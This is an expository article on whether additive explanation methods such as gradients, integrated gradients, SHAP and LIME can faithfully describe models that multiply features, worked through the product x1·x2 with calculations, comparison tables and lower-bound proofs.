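# Faithful explanations of models that multiply features

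## Why the product of two features is a test for explanations

Explainability research tries to describe what a trained model does in terms a person can follow. The model is a function that takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. A large model computes this output from billions of learned numbers, too many for anyone to inspect. An explanation is a simpler object that stands in for the model, either at one input or at every input. Very often it is a list with one number per feature, and the numbers add up to the output.

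People act on explanations that give each feature a number. A lender in the United States who refuses credit must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed naming the groups of features with the largest numbers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this case in detail. The applicant needs the explanation to be faithful, which means that it agrees with what the model does. This is easy to arrange for a model that adds up separate effects of its features. If the model multiplies two features, the effect of each depends on the other, and it is unclear what one number per feature can truthfully convey. The product x1·x2 is about the simplest function that raises this problem.

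The literature usually treats the explanation as a function too. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write f for the model and g for the explanation, which a method selects from a class G of interpretable functions so that g is as close as possible to f on inputs around the one of interest. They proved that eight popular methods fit this scheme. All eight use linear functions for G and differ only in which surrounding inputs they use and how they measure closeness. Simplicity reduces accuracy, and in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out that the loss depends on the inputs that occur in practice. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

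### Additive functions and interactions

A function of two features is additive if it can be written as f(x1, x2) = g1(x1) + g2(x2), where g1 and g2 can have any shape. In a linear function, each part is a coefficient times its feature, plus an optional constant. An additive explanation gives each feature one number and treats the output as their sum.

Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Friedman and Popescu (2008) use this definition in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, and it concerns the model, not the data. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) stress in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that interaction is different from correlation. Wind speed and temperature may be unrelated in the weather records and still interact in a model of bicycle rentals that responds more strongly to wind on cold days.

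Four evaluations of the function are enough to detect an interaction. Take two values a and a' of the first feature, two values b and b' of the second, and compute

f(a,b) − f(a,b') − f(a',b) + f(a',b').

This is the mixed difference. It takes the effect of moving the first feature from a' to a while the second stands at b, and subtracts the effect of the same move while the second stands at b'. If f is additive, g1(a) enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every other term, so the result is zero. The converse also holds. Suppose the mixed difference is zero for all values. Fix a' and b' and rearrange:

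f(a,b) = f(a,b') + f(a',b) − f(a',b').

On the right, one term depends only on a, one depends only on b, and the last is a constant, so f is additive. A function is additive exactly when it has no interaction.

At the four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the mixed difference of the product is 1·1 − 1·0 − 0·1 + 0·0 = 1. An additive function would give 0, so no choice of curves g1 and g2 can make an additive function equal to the product. For arbitrary values, the mixed difference of the product is (a − a')(b − b').

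Friedman and Popescu also give a version for smooth functions, in which the features interact if the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 is nonzero on some part of the inputs. For the product, this derivative is 1 everywhere. The four-point version is safer for neural networks because many of them consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, as *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) notes. For example, the mixed derivative of the single unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is zero wherever it exists, so a naive derivative test would miss the interaction. The mixed difference on the four points is 1, the same as for the product.

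Whether two features interact depends on the whole function. One component is not enough to establish an interaction, because components that each involve both features can cancel one another, as Friedman and Popescu observe. Whether features interact also depends on the output being explained. For positive features, log(x1·x2) = log x1 + log x2, so the logarithm of the product is additive although the product is not.

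### Where networks multiply

Current architectures routinely multiply internal variables. A gate multiplies a signal by a factor, often between 0 and 1, that the network computes from its input. An attention score determines how strongly a language model draws on one token (a word or piece of a word) when it processes another. The score comes from the dot product of two vectors, one for each token. A bilinear layer applies two linear maps to the same input x and multiplies the results element by element, (xW + b) ⊙ (xV + c). Bilinear layers are a simplified form of the gated linear unit, which *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) describes as a common building block of modern foundation models.

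A network that never multiplies features can still approximate their product. With enough ReLU units it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, though it never represents x1·x2 exactly on a whole region. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues proved in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* (2020) that replacing the linear layers of a ReLU network with multiplicative ones strictly enlarges the set of functions it can represent exactly. They also counted the parameters each kind of network needs to learn simple functions of two input vectors to a fixed error. For gating and dot products, the count appeared to grow exponentially with the dimension in ordinary networks but only quadratically in multiplicative ones. Plain addition was easier for the ordinary network. A product in a model may therefore be an explicit operation in the architecture or an approximation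 built from many piecewise linear units.

### Three claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a list of numbers is faithful until someone states a definite claim about what the numbers mean. The list alone does not settle this, they argue, because one reader may take the numbers as predictions of how the output will change, and another as a ranking of the features by importance. For products, we need to distinguish three claims.

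The output claim is that the explanation reproduces the model's output at the input in question. The change claim is that it predicts how the output changes when features change. The construction claim is that it shows which operations the model performs on which features to build the output.

Suppose the model is the product, the input is (1,1), and the explanation is the sum ½x1 + ½x2. The table compares the model, the explanation, and the ReLU unit from above on the four points.

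| Input | x1·x2 | ½x1 + ½x2 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed difference | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At (1,1) the sum correctly gives 1, so the output claim holds. If we then set x1 to 0, the sum falls to half, but the model returns 0. Setting x2 to 0 as well removes the other half of the sum but doesn't change the model's output, so the change claim fails. The construction claim also fails, because the sum describes two parts that work independently, whereas the model performs a single operation that needs both features.

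The output claim is easy to satisfy, because for any model and any input one can find numbers that add up to the output. Many methods guarantee this by design. One is SHAP, a widely used method that divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. Its numbers always sum to the output minus a fixed constant. Dasgupta and colleagues used this to prove that two inputs with the same SHAP explanation always have the same prediction. But a guarantee about the sum doesn't establish how the output changes when a feature changes.

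The change claim can also be true when the construction claim is false. The ReLU unit in the table matches the product on all four points, and therefore on every change between them, but it uses addition and a threshold. If the features only take the values 0 and 1, no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two functions. At (½,½), however, the product is ¼ and the unit's output is 0.

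Something similar happens in small trained networks. *How far can observation take us* reports an experiment on a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The network was trained on exclusive-or, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A search through the network's parts found several that were wired differently but all gave the correct output for all four inputs. Testing them on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range did not single one out either.

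Explanations that replace part of a model run the same risk. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied transcoders, sparse substitutes that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. When one data point recurred often in the training data, a transcoder trained on a layer that computes absolute values acquired a special unit for that point, although the original layer treats it like any other. Olah calls the note very preliminary. A later paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found a related error in a toy model of logical functions with a known construction. Transcoders that span several layers rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, and the behaviour still matched. Evidence for the construction claim therefore has to come from inside the model, or from knowing in advance how someone built it.

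### The expressivity gap

The expressivity of a model, or of a form of explanation, is the set of functions it can represent. A network that multiplies features can represent x1·x2, but an additive explanation cannot. This mismatch is the expressivity gap. Han and colleagues measure it by finding the largest error of each explanation g over all inputs, then taking the smallest of these errors across the set G of available explanations. If the model belongs to G, the gap is zero and a suitable method can recover the model completely. If the gap is greater than zero, an explanation that is accurate around one input must be wrong somewhere else.

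The argument applies to one fixed sum. Many methods instead compute a new set of linear coefficients for each input, called a per-input linear explanation. Together, these sets can reproduce all the outputs of a product without contradicting the mixed difference. The change claim can still fail, because the coefficients that fit one input need not fit its neighbour, and a reader who has only one set cannot tell how they will vary. Butler and colleagues make a similar point about attributions, which are the shares of an output or of a change in output that a method assigns to individual features. They note that one cannot detect an interaction from the attributions alone.

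How much a reader learns from an explanation thus depends on what they already know about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the output alone does. They proved that a gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each feature, is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The same is true of SHAP values if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative once the reader knows the model is simple enough, for instance that its gradients and curvatures are small or that the tree is shallow.

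One can narrow the gap by changing either the explanation or the model. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes increasingly flexible forms of explanation, from linear functions to sums of curves to sums that also include terms for groups of interacting features. A term for the pair x1 and x2 is enough to express the product exactly. Developers can also build networks that are additive by design, but these lose some accuracy on tasks that depend on interactions.

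Additive networks are also much easier to explain with guarantees. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a kind of explanation that contains no sum. The explanation is the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within a given range. In an additive network, the number of formal checks needed to find this set grows only linearly with the number of features. If the network may contain interactions, even only among groups of some fixed size, finding the set is in the worst case as hard as it is for networks in general.

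### Why the product

Features can interact in endless ways, so the choice of the product needs a reason. When two features take only the values 0 and 1, the product is the only interaction they can have. Any function of two such features has the form c0 + c1·x1 + c2·x2 + c12·x1·x2, and the coefficient c12 is the mixed difference. It is −2 for exclusive-or and −1 for "or", which returns 1 when at least one input is 1. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post written mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describe a case much like "or" in which a classifier still recognises a long sentence as French after one word is replaced with English, because the remaining words suffice, but changes its output when every word is replaced.

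For continuous features, the product is the simplest smooth interaction. If one feature changes by a small amount h and the other by a small amount k, the mixed difference of any smooth function is approximately h·k times its mixed second derivative. Smooth interactions therefore look like products over small changes wherever that derivative is not zero. For x1·x2, the derivative is constant and the approximation is exact. The dependence between the features is also easy to see because, as MacLeod and colleagues note in using the same function as their worked example, x1 does not matter when x2 is 0.

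The other advantage is that the right answer is known. When researchers write down the product themselves, they know its output at every input, the effect of every change and the operation itself, so they can check an explanation's claims about all three. When they train a network to imitate the product, they know the target outputs and changes but have to discover how the network works. In a language model, even the relevant features are usually uncertain. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a form of explanation that has x1·x2 among its building blocks will handle the product perfectly but may still do badly on a threshold such as the ReLU unit.

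## What linear explanations say about a product, by calculation

The common linear explanations of the product differ even at a single input. The example throughout is f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at (3,2), where the output is 6.

Part of the disagreement arises because some methods report slopes and others report contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Both lists are correct, and in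 a linear model multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives the contribution, but this conversion fails for a product.

### Gradient and gradient times input

Each entry of the gradient is the slope for one feature while the others stay fixed. For the product, the slope for x1 is x2 and the slope for x2 is x1, so at (3,2) the gradient is (2,3). If x1 rises from 3 to 3.1, the output rises from 6 to 6.2, as the slope of 2 predicts. The product is linear in each feature separately, so such a prediction is exact for a change of any size, provided only one feature moves. If x1 changes by h and x2 by k, the output changes by

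(3 + h)(2 + k) − 6 = 2h + 3k + hk.

The gradient gives 2h + 3k and omits hk, the mixed difference from the previous section. With h = k = 0.1, it predicts a rise of 0.5, and the true rise is 0.51. With h = k = 1, it predicts 5, and the true rise is 6.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its feature. This gives 2·3 = 6 for x1 and 3·2 = 6 for x2, which sum to 12, twice the output. The method is still in use, and according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it shows the important features more sharply than the plain gradient does. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret it more precisely as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

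That estimate is exact for each feature taken alone. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 6, and so does setting x2 to 0. The error comes from adding the two decreases, because once one factor is 0, setting the other to 0 changes nothing. In the formula above, h = −3 and k = −2 give 2h + 3k = −12, and adding the omitted term hk = 6 gives the correct change of −6. With three factors, the decreases would add up to three times the output.

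The same double counting can affect DeepLIFT, which compares each network unit's activation with its activation at some other input. Ancona and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), for which DeepLIFT's attributions do not add up to the change in output. The output rises from 0 at (0,0) to 4 at (3,2), but their version of the method assigns 4 to each feature, for a total of 8. In their experiments, DeepLIFT's attributions were usually close to those of integrated gradients, the method described next, but the two diverged on a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals.

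### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

One way to prevent double counting is to fix the total in advance and divide it among the features. The total is usually the output at the input of interest minus the output at a reference point, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a completely black picture for an image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this comparison on the grounds that people assign blame by imagining what would have happened without the supposed cause.

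Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from the reference point r to the input x. It averages each feature's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travels:

attribution of feature i = (xi − ri) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (r + t(x − r)) dt.

With (0,0) as the reference point, the features are at (3t, 2t) after a fraction t of the path, so the slope for x1 is 2t. This slope averages 1, and x1 changes by 3, so its attribution is 3. The slope for x2 is 3t, which averages 1.5, and x2 changes by 2, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions sum to the output, 6.

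The equal split depends on using a straight path. Any path from (0,0) to (3,2) along which neither feature decreases divides a rectangle with sides 3 and 2. The area below the path is the attribution of x1, and the area above it is the attribution of x2. Raising x1 first gives (0,6), raising x2 first gives (6,0), and the paths in between give every other split of 6. The straight path is the diagonal, which cuts the rectangle in half and gives (3,3). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. This makes it a sensible convention, but nothing in the product itself corresponds to two shares of 3.

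Shapley values give the same answer. In game theory, they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a model, we switch the features one at a time from their reference values to their actual values and credit each feature with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds SHAP on this rule. With two features, there are only two orders. If x1 switches first, the output stays at 0 until x2 switches and raises it to 6, so x2 receives all 6. In the other order, x1 receives all 6. The averages are again (3,3).

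Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on x1·x2 for every input and every reference point, because the slope with respect to one feature is linear in the other. They can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at (1,3) with (0,0) as the reference point. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1, while the Shapley values are ½ for each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

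### Changing the reference point

For a general reference point (r1, r2), both methods divide the change in the product as follows:

- x1 receives (x1 − r1) · (x2 + r2)/2
- x2 receives (x2 − r2) · (x1 + r1)/2

Each feature's attribution is its change times the average of the other feature's old and new values. Shrikumar and colleagues derived the same split as a rule for units that multiply, and they present it as one viable choice.

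SHAP usually uses a distribution of inputs, such as the training data, as its reference. For each feature that has not yet switched, it draws values from that distribution, then averages the resulting outputs. If the features are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the formulas still hold with the feature means in place of r1 and r2.

If both means are 1, the average output is 1, which leaves 5 to divide. The first feature receives (3 − 1)·(2 + 1)/2 = 3 and the second receives (2 − 1)·(3 + 1)/2 = 2. If the means are instead 4 and 1, the average output is 4, which leaves 2 to divide. The first feature then receives (3 − 4)·(2 + 1)/2 = −1.5 and the second receives (2 − 1)·(3 + 4)/2 = 3.5.

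The attribution of x1 has changed from 3 to −1.5, although the function and the input are the same. The factor (2 + 1)/2 is the same in both calculations, so the change of sign comes entirely from x1 − r1, which is positive when the mean is 1 and negative when it is 4. The negative attribution means that the output is lower than it would be with a more typical value of x1. Raising x1 would still raise the output, since the slope at (3,2) is still 2. Similarly, a lender's model that rewards income could give an applicant's income a positive attribution when the applicant is compared with poorer applicants and a negative one when compared with richer applicants.

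A linear function can produce this reversal too, because a feature's SHAP value is then its coefficient times its distance from its mean. For the product, the SHAP value also depends on the other feature's mean. If the first mean stays at 1 and the second rises from 1 to 4, x1's attribution doubles from 3 to 6. If the second mean is −4, x1's attribution is −2, even though 3 is above the mean of x1 and a higher x1 would raise the output at (3,2). This happens because one of the two orders switches x1 while x2 is still negative on average, and a higher x1 lowers the product when x2 is negative.

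An attribution can also be zero for a feature that affects the output. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, study the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 with features that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At (1, −0.7), the SHAP value of x1 is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0. The slope for x1 at that point is 1 + 2·(−0.7) = −0.4, so changing x1 would change the output. The SHAP value is zero because, at this point, the positive contribution from x1 on its own cancels the negative one from the interaction.

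Averaging the attributions over many inputs can hide the product completely. If x1 and x2 are independent and both have mean 0, each gets an attribution of x1·x2/2. For any fixed x1, this averages to 0 over the values of x2. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, trained a network on a function that includes the term x1·x2, with features spread evenly between −1 and 1. They then used three methods to summarise the network with one curve per feature. The curves for x1 and x2 looked the same as the curves of the function's separate terms in x1 and x2.

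### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. LIME generates variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function to the outputs by minimizing squared error, with more weight on variations closer to the original. The coefficients of that function are the explanation.

For the product, the simplest version of this procedure gives the gradient. Write d1 = x1 − 3 and d2 = x2 − 2, so that

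x1·x2 = 6 + 2·d1 + 3·d2 + d1·d2.

If the weighted samples spread symmetrically around (3,2) and independently in the two features, the term d1·d2 is uncorrelated with d1 and d2, so the best linear fit is 6 + 2·d1 + 3·d2. The fit is the same for wide and narrow neighbourhoods, but the error d1·d2 at individual samples grows with the width, and the coefficients alone don't show this.

LIME's standard implementation for tabular data works differently, and its results are harder to interpret. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe its steps in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. By default, it divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the data. It draws 5,000 samples, choosing a bin at random for each feature and then a value within that bin. For each sample and feature, it records a 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the input being explained and a 0 otherwise. It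 then fits a weighted linear function of these zeros and ones to the model's outputs. A feature's coefficient therefore compares the bin containing the input's value with the feature's other bins, and is not a slope.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that with enough samples the coefficients settle at values given by an explicit formula, provided the model is bounded and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients. They applied the formula to multiplicative functions, f = f1(x1)·f2(x2)·…·fd(xd). Each coefficient is then a constant common to all features, multiplied by a quantity that depends only on that feature's own factor and bins. A feature that the function does not use has a constant factor and gets a coefficient of zero, which they also proved for any bounded function. The other factors affect a feature's coefficient only through the common constant, which scales all the coefficients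 equally and does not show which features multiply each other.

Suppose Tabular LIME explains the product x1·x2 at (3,2), where both features range from 0.5 to 4.5, the bins are centred on 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all samples have equal weight. When x1 is in its own bin, the average output is 3·2.5 = 7.5, because x2 averages 2.5 over its bins. When x1 is in one of the other bins, the average output is about 5.83, so the coefficient of x1 is the difference, about 1.67. The same calculation for x2 gives 5 − 6.67, or about −1.67. Because 2 is low compared with the other bins, Tabular LIME gives x2 a negative coefficient, even though the product's slope with respect to x2 is 3 at this point.

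All inputs in the same pair of bins receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. In this example, (2.6, 1.6) and (3.4, 2.4) have the same coefficients as (3, 2), although the model outputs 4.16 for the first and 8.16 for the second. As Garreau and von Luxburg note, one fitted function cannot match the model's differing outputs throughout a bin, so even the claim about the output does not hold in general.

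The coefficients also depend on the method's settings. On a model trained on wine data, the sign of a coefficient changed with the bandwidth, which controls how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from the input. For a linear model and an input near the middle of the data, using five bins instead of four brought all the coefficients close to zero.

They also analyse a product of two yes-or-no conditions, a function that is 1 when both features lie within certain limits (inside a rectangle) and 0 otherwise. When x1 is within its limits but x2 is far outside, changing x1 alone has no effect. Tabular LIME still gives x1 a positive coefficient, because its samples include distant values of x2 for which x1 does matter. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this undesirable.

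### Different functions with the same explanation

The table collects the answers for x1·x2 at (3,2). The last line uses the bins from the example above.

| Method | Reference point or means | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 2 | 3 | not a total |
| Gradient times input | none | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | (0,0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | (0,0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
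| Shapley values | (1,1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley values | (4,1) | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| LIME, symmetric samples | none | 2 | 3 | not a total |
| LIME, four bins | none | 1.67 | −1.67 | not a total |

Of these, only the gradient and the symmetric version of LIME give the correct slopes. Dividing the attributions (3,3) by the feature values, which works in the investment model, here gives 1 and 1.5. These are half the true slopes, because integrated gradients averages the slopes over a path on which they grow from zero. Like the sum ½x1 + ½x2 in the previous section, the attributions also understate the loss when one feature drops to zero, giving 3 instead of 6. No pair of numbers can predict the loss for each feature alone and, by their sum, for both together, since the loss is 6 in all three cases.

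None of the lists shows that one feature sets the slope of the other. The gradient (2,3) contains the two feature values in reverse order, but only a reader who already knows the formula could recognise them. The additive function 2x1 + 3x2 − 6 has the same output, gradient and gradient times input as the product at (3,2), but its slopes never change. Another additive function, x1 + 1.5·x2, has the same output at that point and the same attributions (3,3) from the reference point (0,0).

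Even combining these methods would not settle the matter. Consider

g(x1, x2) = x1²/3 + 3x2²/4.

The function g(x1, x2) = x1²/3 + 3x2²/4 outputs 3 + 3 = 6 at (3,2). Its gradient there is (2x1/3, 3x2/2) = (2,3), so gradient times input gives (6,6). Each term rises from 0 to 3 as its feature moves from zero to its actual value, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (3,3). g matches the product x1x2 on the output and all four explanations, yet its features do not interact. If x1 drops to 0, g falls to 3 while the product falls to 0.

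Integrated gradients cannot distinguish the two functions because it evaluates slopes only on the line from (0,0) to (3,2). At the point (3t, 2t), both functions equal 6t² and have the gradient (2t, 3t). The Shapley calculation also evaluates inputs off that line, where the functions differ. When x1 switches first, the successive changes are 0 and 6 for the product but 3 and 3 for g. The difference disappears only when the method averages over the two orders.

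*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) shows what this averaging can hide in a trained model. Its random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts whether a passenger survived the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it gives a survival probability of 96%. With Break Down, a method that reports the changes for one chosen order, travelling in second class lowers the probability by 7 percentage points if ticket class comes before age, but raises it by 48 points if class comes after age. The order would make no difference for an additive model, so the change of sign reveals an interaction between age and class. The SHAP value for class is a single number, an increase of 24 points. LIME gives class a slightly negative coefficient and also disagrees with SHAP on the signs for age and sex. The paper suggests that interactions may explain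 the disagreement. The calculations above suggest another cause, since LIME's bins and SHAP's averages make different comparisons even on a simple product.

One set of attributions cannot reveal the interaction, as Butler and colleagues noted, but a reader who can request further explanations can detect it by comparing them. At (3,5) the gradient of the product is (5,3), so the slope for x1 has changed although only x2 has moved. Changing the reference point can also expose the interaction. In an additive function, the attribution of x1 depends on the reference value of x1 but not on that of x2. For the product, the attribution of x1 doubled when the mean of x2 rose from 1 to 4.

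When a model combines a product with other terms, a single list of attributions can also misrepresent which features matter most. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use the function X1 + 2·X2·X3, which equals 3 at (1,1,1), with independent features whose means are all zero. The first term contributes 1, and the Shapley values divide the product's 2 equally, so each feature receives 1. The additive function X1 + X2 + X3 would receive the same attributions. Sivill and Flach accept that equal credit makes sense as a division of the change from the average prediction. But a small change in X2 or X3 has twice the effect of the same change in X1. Setting either to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting X1 to zero lowers it by only 1. A developer who used the attributions to decide which input to measure more carefully would have no reason to choose X2 or X3 over X1, although errors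 in them would distort the output twice as much.

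## Proofs that additive explanations of products must err

The errors in the previous section came from particular methods, so a better method might avoid them. Ruling that out requires a proof that every possible list of numbers errs by at least some amount. Two short calculations prove this for the product. One switches whole features on and off, and the other changes both features at random.

### Inserting features from zero

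An additive explanation of x1·x2 at (1,1) assigns the features attributions a1 and a2. The input starts at (0,0), and inserting a feature switches it from 0 to its actual value of 1. The explanation predicts that the output rises by the sum of the inserted features' attributions.

| Inserted | Actual rise | Predicted rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | a1 | \|a1\| |
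| x2 | 0 | a2 | \|a2\| |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | a1 + a2 | \|1 − a1 − a2\| |

The three quantities a1, a2 and 1 − a1 − a2 always sum to 1, so their absolute values sum to at least 1. Any pair of attributions therefore has a total error of at least 1.

Many pairs reach this minimum, including the Shapley values (½,½) and the pair (0,0), which gives neither feature any credit. The Shapley values are off by ½ when only one feature is included and exact when both are. The pair (0,0) has no error for either feature alone but misses the whole output when both are included. Total absolute error therefore does not distinguish a standard attribution from one that assigns no credit at all.

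If we square the errors, the Shapley values and the zeros no longer tie, but the best pair is now (⅓,⅓). Its total squared error is ⅓, against ½ for the Shapley values and 1 for the zeros. If we instead start at (1,1) and delete features, deleting either feature or both lowers the output by 1, and the best pair is (⅔,⅔). The function and the input are the same in both cases, so the best numbers depend on which changes we use the explanation to predict.

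### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, let the user choose these changes. They subtract a random perturbation I = (I1, I2) from the input and compare the actual fall in output with the fall that the explanation predicts. With coefficients φ1 and φ2, the infidelity is the mean squared gap:

E[(φ1·I1 + φ2·I2 − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

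For the product, the actual fall is x2·I1 + x1·I2 − I1·I2, so the gap is

(φ1 − x2)·I1 + (φ2 − x1)·I2 + I1·I2.

Suppose the two perturbations are independent and symmetric around zero, each with standard deviation σ. When we square the gap and take the mean, every cross term contains a factor that averages to zero. What remains is

σ²·(φ1 − x2)² + σ²·(φ2 − x1)² + σ⁴.

The first two terms vanish when φ = (x2, x1), which is the gradient. The σ⁴ term remains for any choice of coefficients, so no linear explanation has an infidelity below σ⁴. Replacing the linear terms with nonlinear functions of each perturbation would not lower this bound. I1·I2 averages to zero over I2 for any fixed I1, and over I1 for any fixed I2, so no function of one perturbation alone predicts any part of this product.

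How much this matters depends on the size of the changes. The table gives the values for the product at (3,2), where the mean squared change in output is 13σ² + σ⁴.

| σ | Lowest infidelity | Mean squared change | Share that the gradient misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1301 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 7% |
| 3 | 81 | 198 | 41% |

The gradient is almost perfect for small changes, but for changes as large as the features, its infidelity is about two fifths of the mean squared change in the output. At (0,0) both slopes are zero, so the gradient gives a predicted change of zero at any σ. Integrated gradients does worse on this test. Dividing its attributions at (3,2) by the feature values gives the coefficients 1 and 1.5, which add 3.25σ² to the infidelity. The infidelity is then over 300 times the minimum at σ = 0.1 and about a third above it at σ = 3.

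Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, arrive at the gradient in another way. They require each score to be proportional to the change in output when its feature changes, and they prove that a method with this property either agrees with the gradient or uses a worse approximation of the model. They also require the sign of each score to match the direction the output moves. For many models this can hold only close to the input, but for the product the gradient meets this requirement at any distance, because the requirement is defined by changing one feature at a time.

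An explanation of the product can have zero infidelity under other perturbations. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the perturbation always removes one whole feature, the best explanation gives the fall in output for each removal. At (3,2) both falls are 6, so dividing by the feature values gives coefficients of 2 and 3, and the infidelity is zero. If the perturbation always moves the input to the same reference point, any list of coefficients that predicts this one change has zero infidelity. With (0,0) as the reference point, the coefficients (1, 1.5), (2, 0) and (0, 3) all qualify. The gradient does not, since it predicts a fall of 12 instead of 6. Low infidelity is therefore evidence about a product only if the test moves both features together, in more than one way.

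Methods whose attributions must sum to the change in output have to put the term I1·I2 somewhere. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study every method that meets three common requirements:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference point.
- Sensitivity: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
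- Linearity: the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

They proved that, for a smooth model, any such method returns the gradient times the distance from the reference point, plus the method's attributions for a remainder that captures the model's curvature. For the product at (1,1) with reference point (0,0), the first part is (1,1). The remainder, as a function of the inputs z1 and z2, is (z1 − 1)·(z2 − 1), which is again a product. Its attributions must sum to −1, but the theorem does not specify how to divide that total between the two features. Integrated gradients and Shapley values assign −½ to each, which gives final attributions of (½,½).

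### Products of many features

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the insertion calculation to more features. It studies networks whose output is a weighted sum of terms, each of which depends on a subset of the features. In the per-feature version, each term depends on a single feature. The insertion error for a set of features is the gap between the sum of their contributions and the actual rise in output when they are inserted. The deletion error is the same gap for the fall in output when they are set to zero. The paper looks for the contributions that minimise the total of these errors over all 2^d subsets of d features. This optimisation problem is a linear program, so standard software can find the exact minimum, and any feasible solution of its companion problem, the dual, gives a guaranteed lower bound on that minimum.

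You et al. apply this to two functions of features that are 0 or 1, at the input where all are 1. The monomial is the product of all d features. It is easy for insertion, because a list of zeros errs only on the full set, for a total error of 1. Deletion is harder, since removing any feature brings the output to 0. The binomial is a sum of two products that share a third of the features, such as x1·x2·x3·x4 + x3·x4·x5·x6, and for this function insertion is hard too. They prove lower bounds for both hard cases in terms of the dual. Because these bounds are not formulas in d, they solve the programs for 2 to 20 features and fit exponential curves to the results. The monomial's curve grows by a factor of about 1.94 with each added feature, and the binomial's by about 1.22. They conjecture that the growth continues and conclude that per-feature networks "cannot model even simple polynomials".

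The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, however, so the average error falls even though the total grows by a factor of 1.22. One can check this for the binomial without the linear program. If every feature is assigned zero, the error on each subset equals the output. The output is positive only when the inserted set contains all of one of the two products, and each product has 2^(d/3) such sets. The total error of the zeros is 2·2^(d/3), so the minimum total error is at most this. At 18 features this bound is 128, slightly below the 139 that the fitted curve gives, so the curve is only a rough guide.

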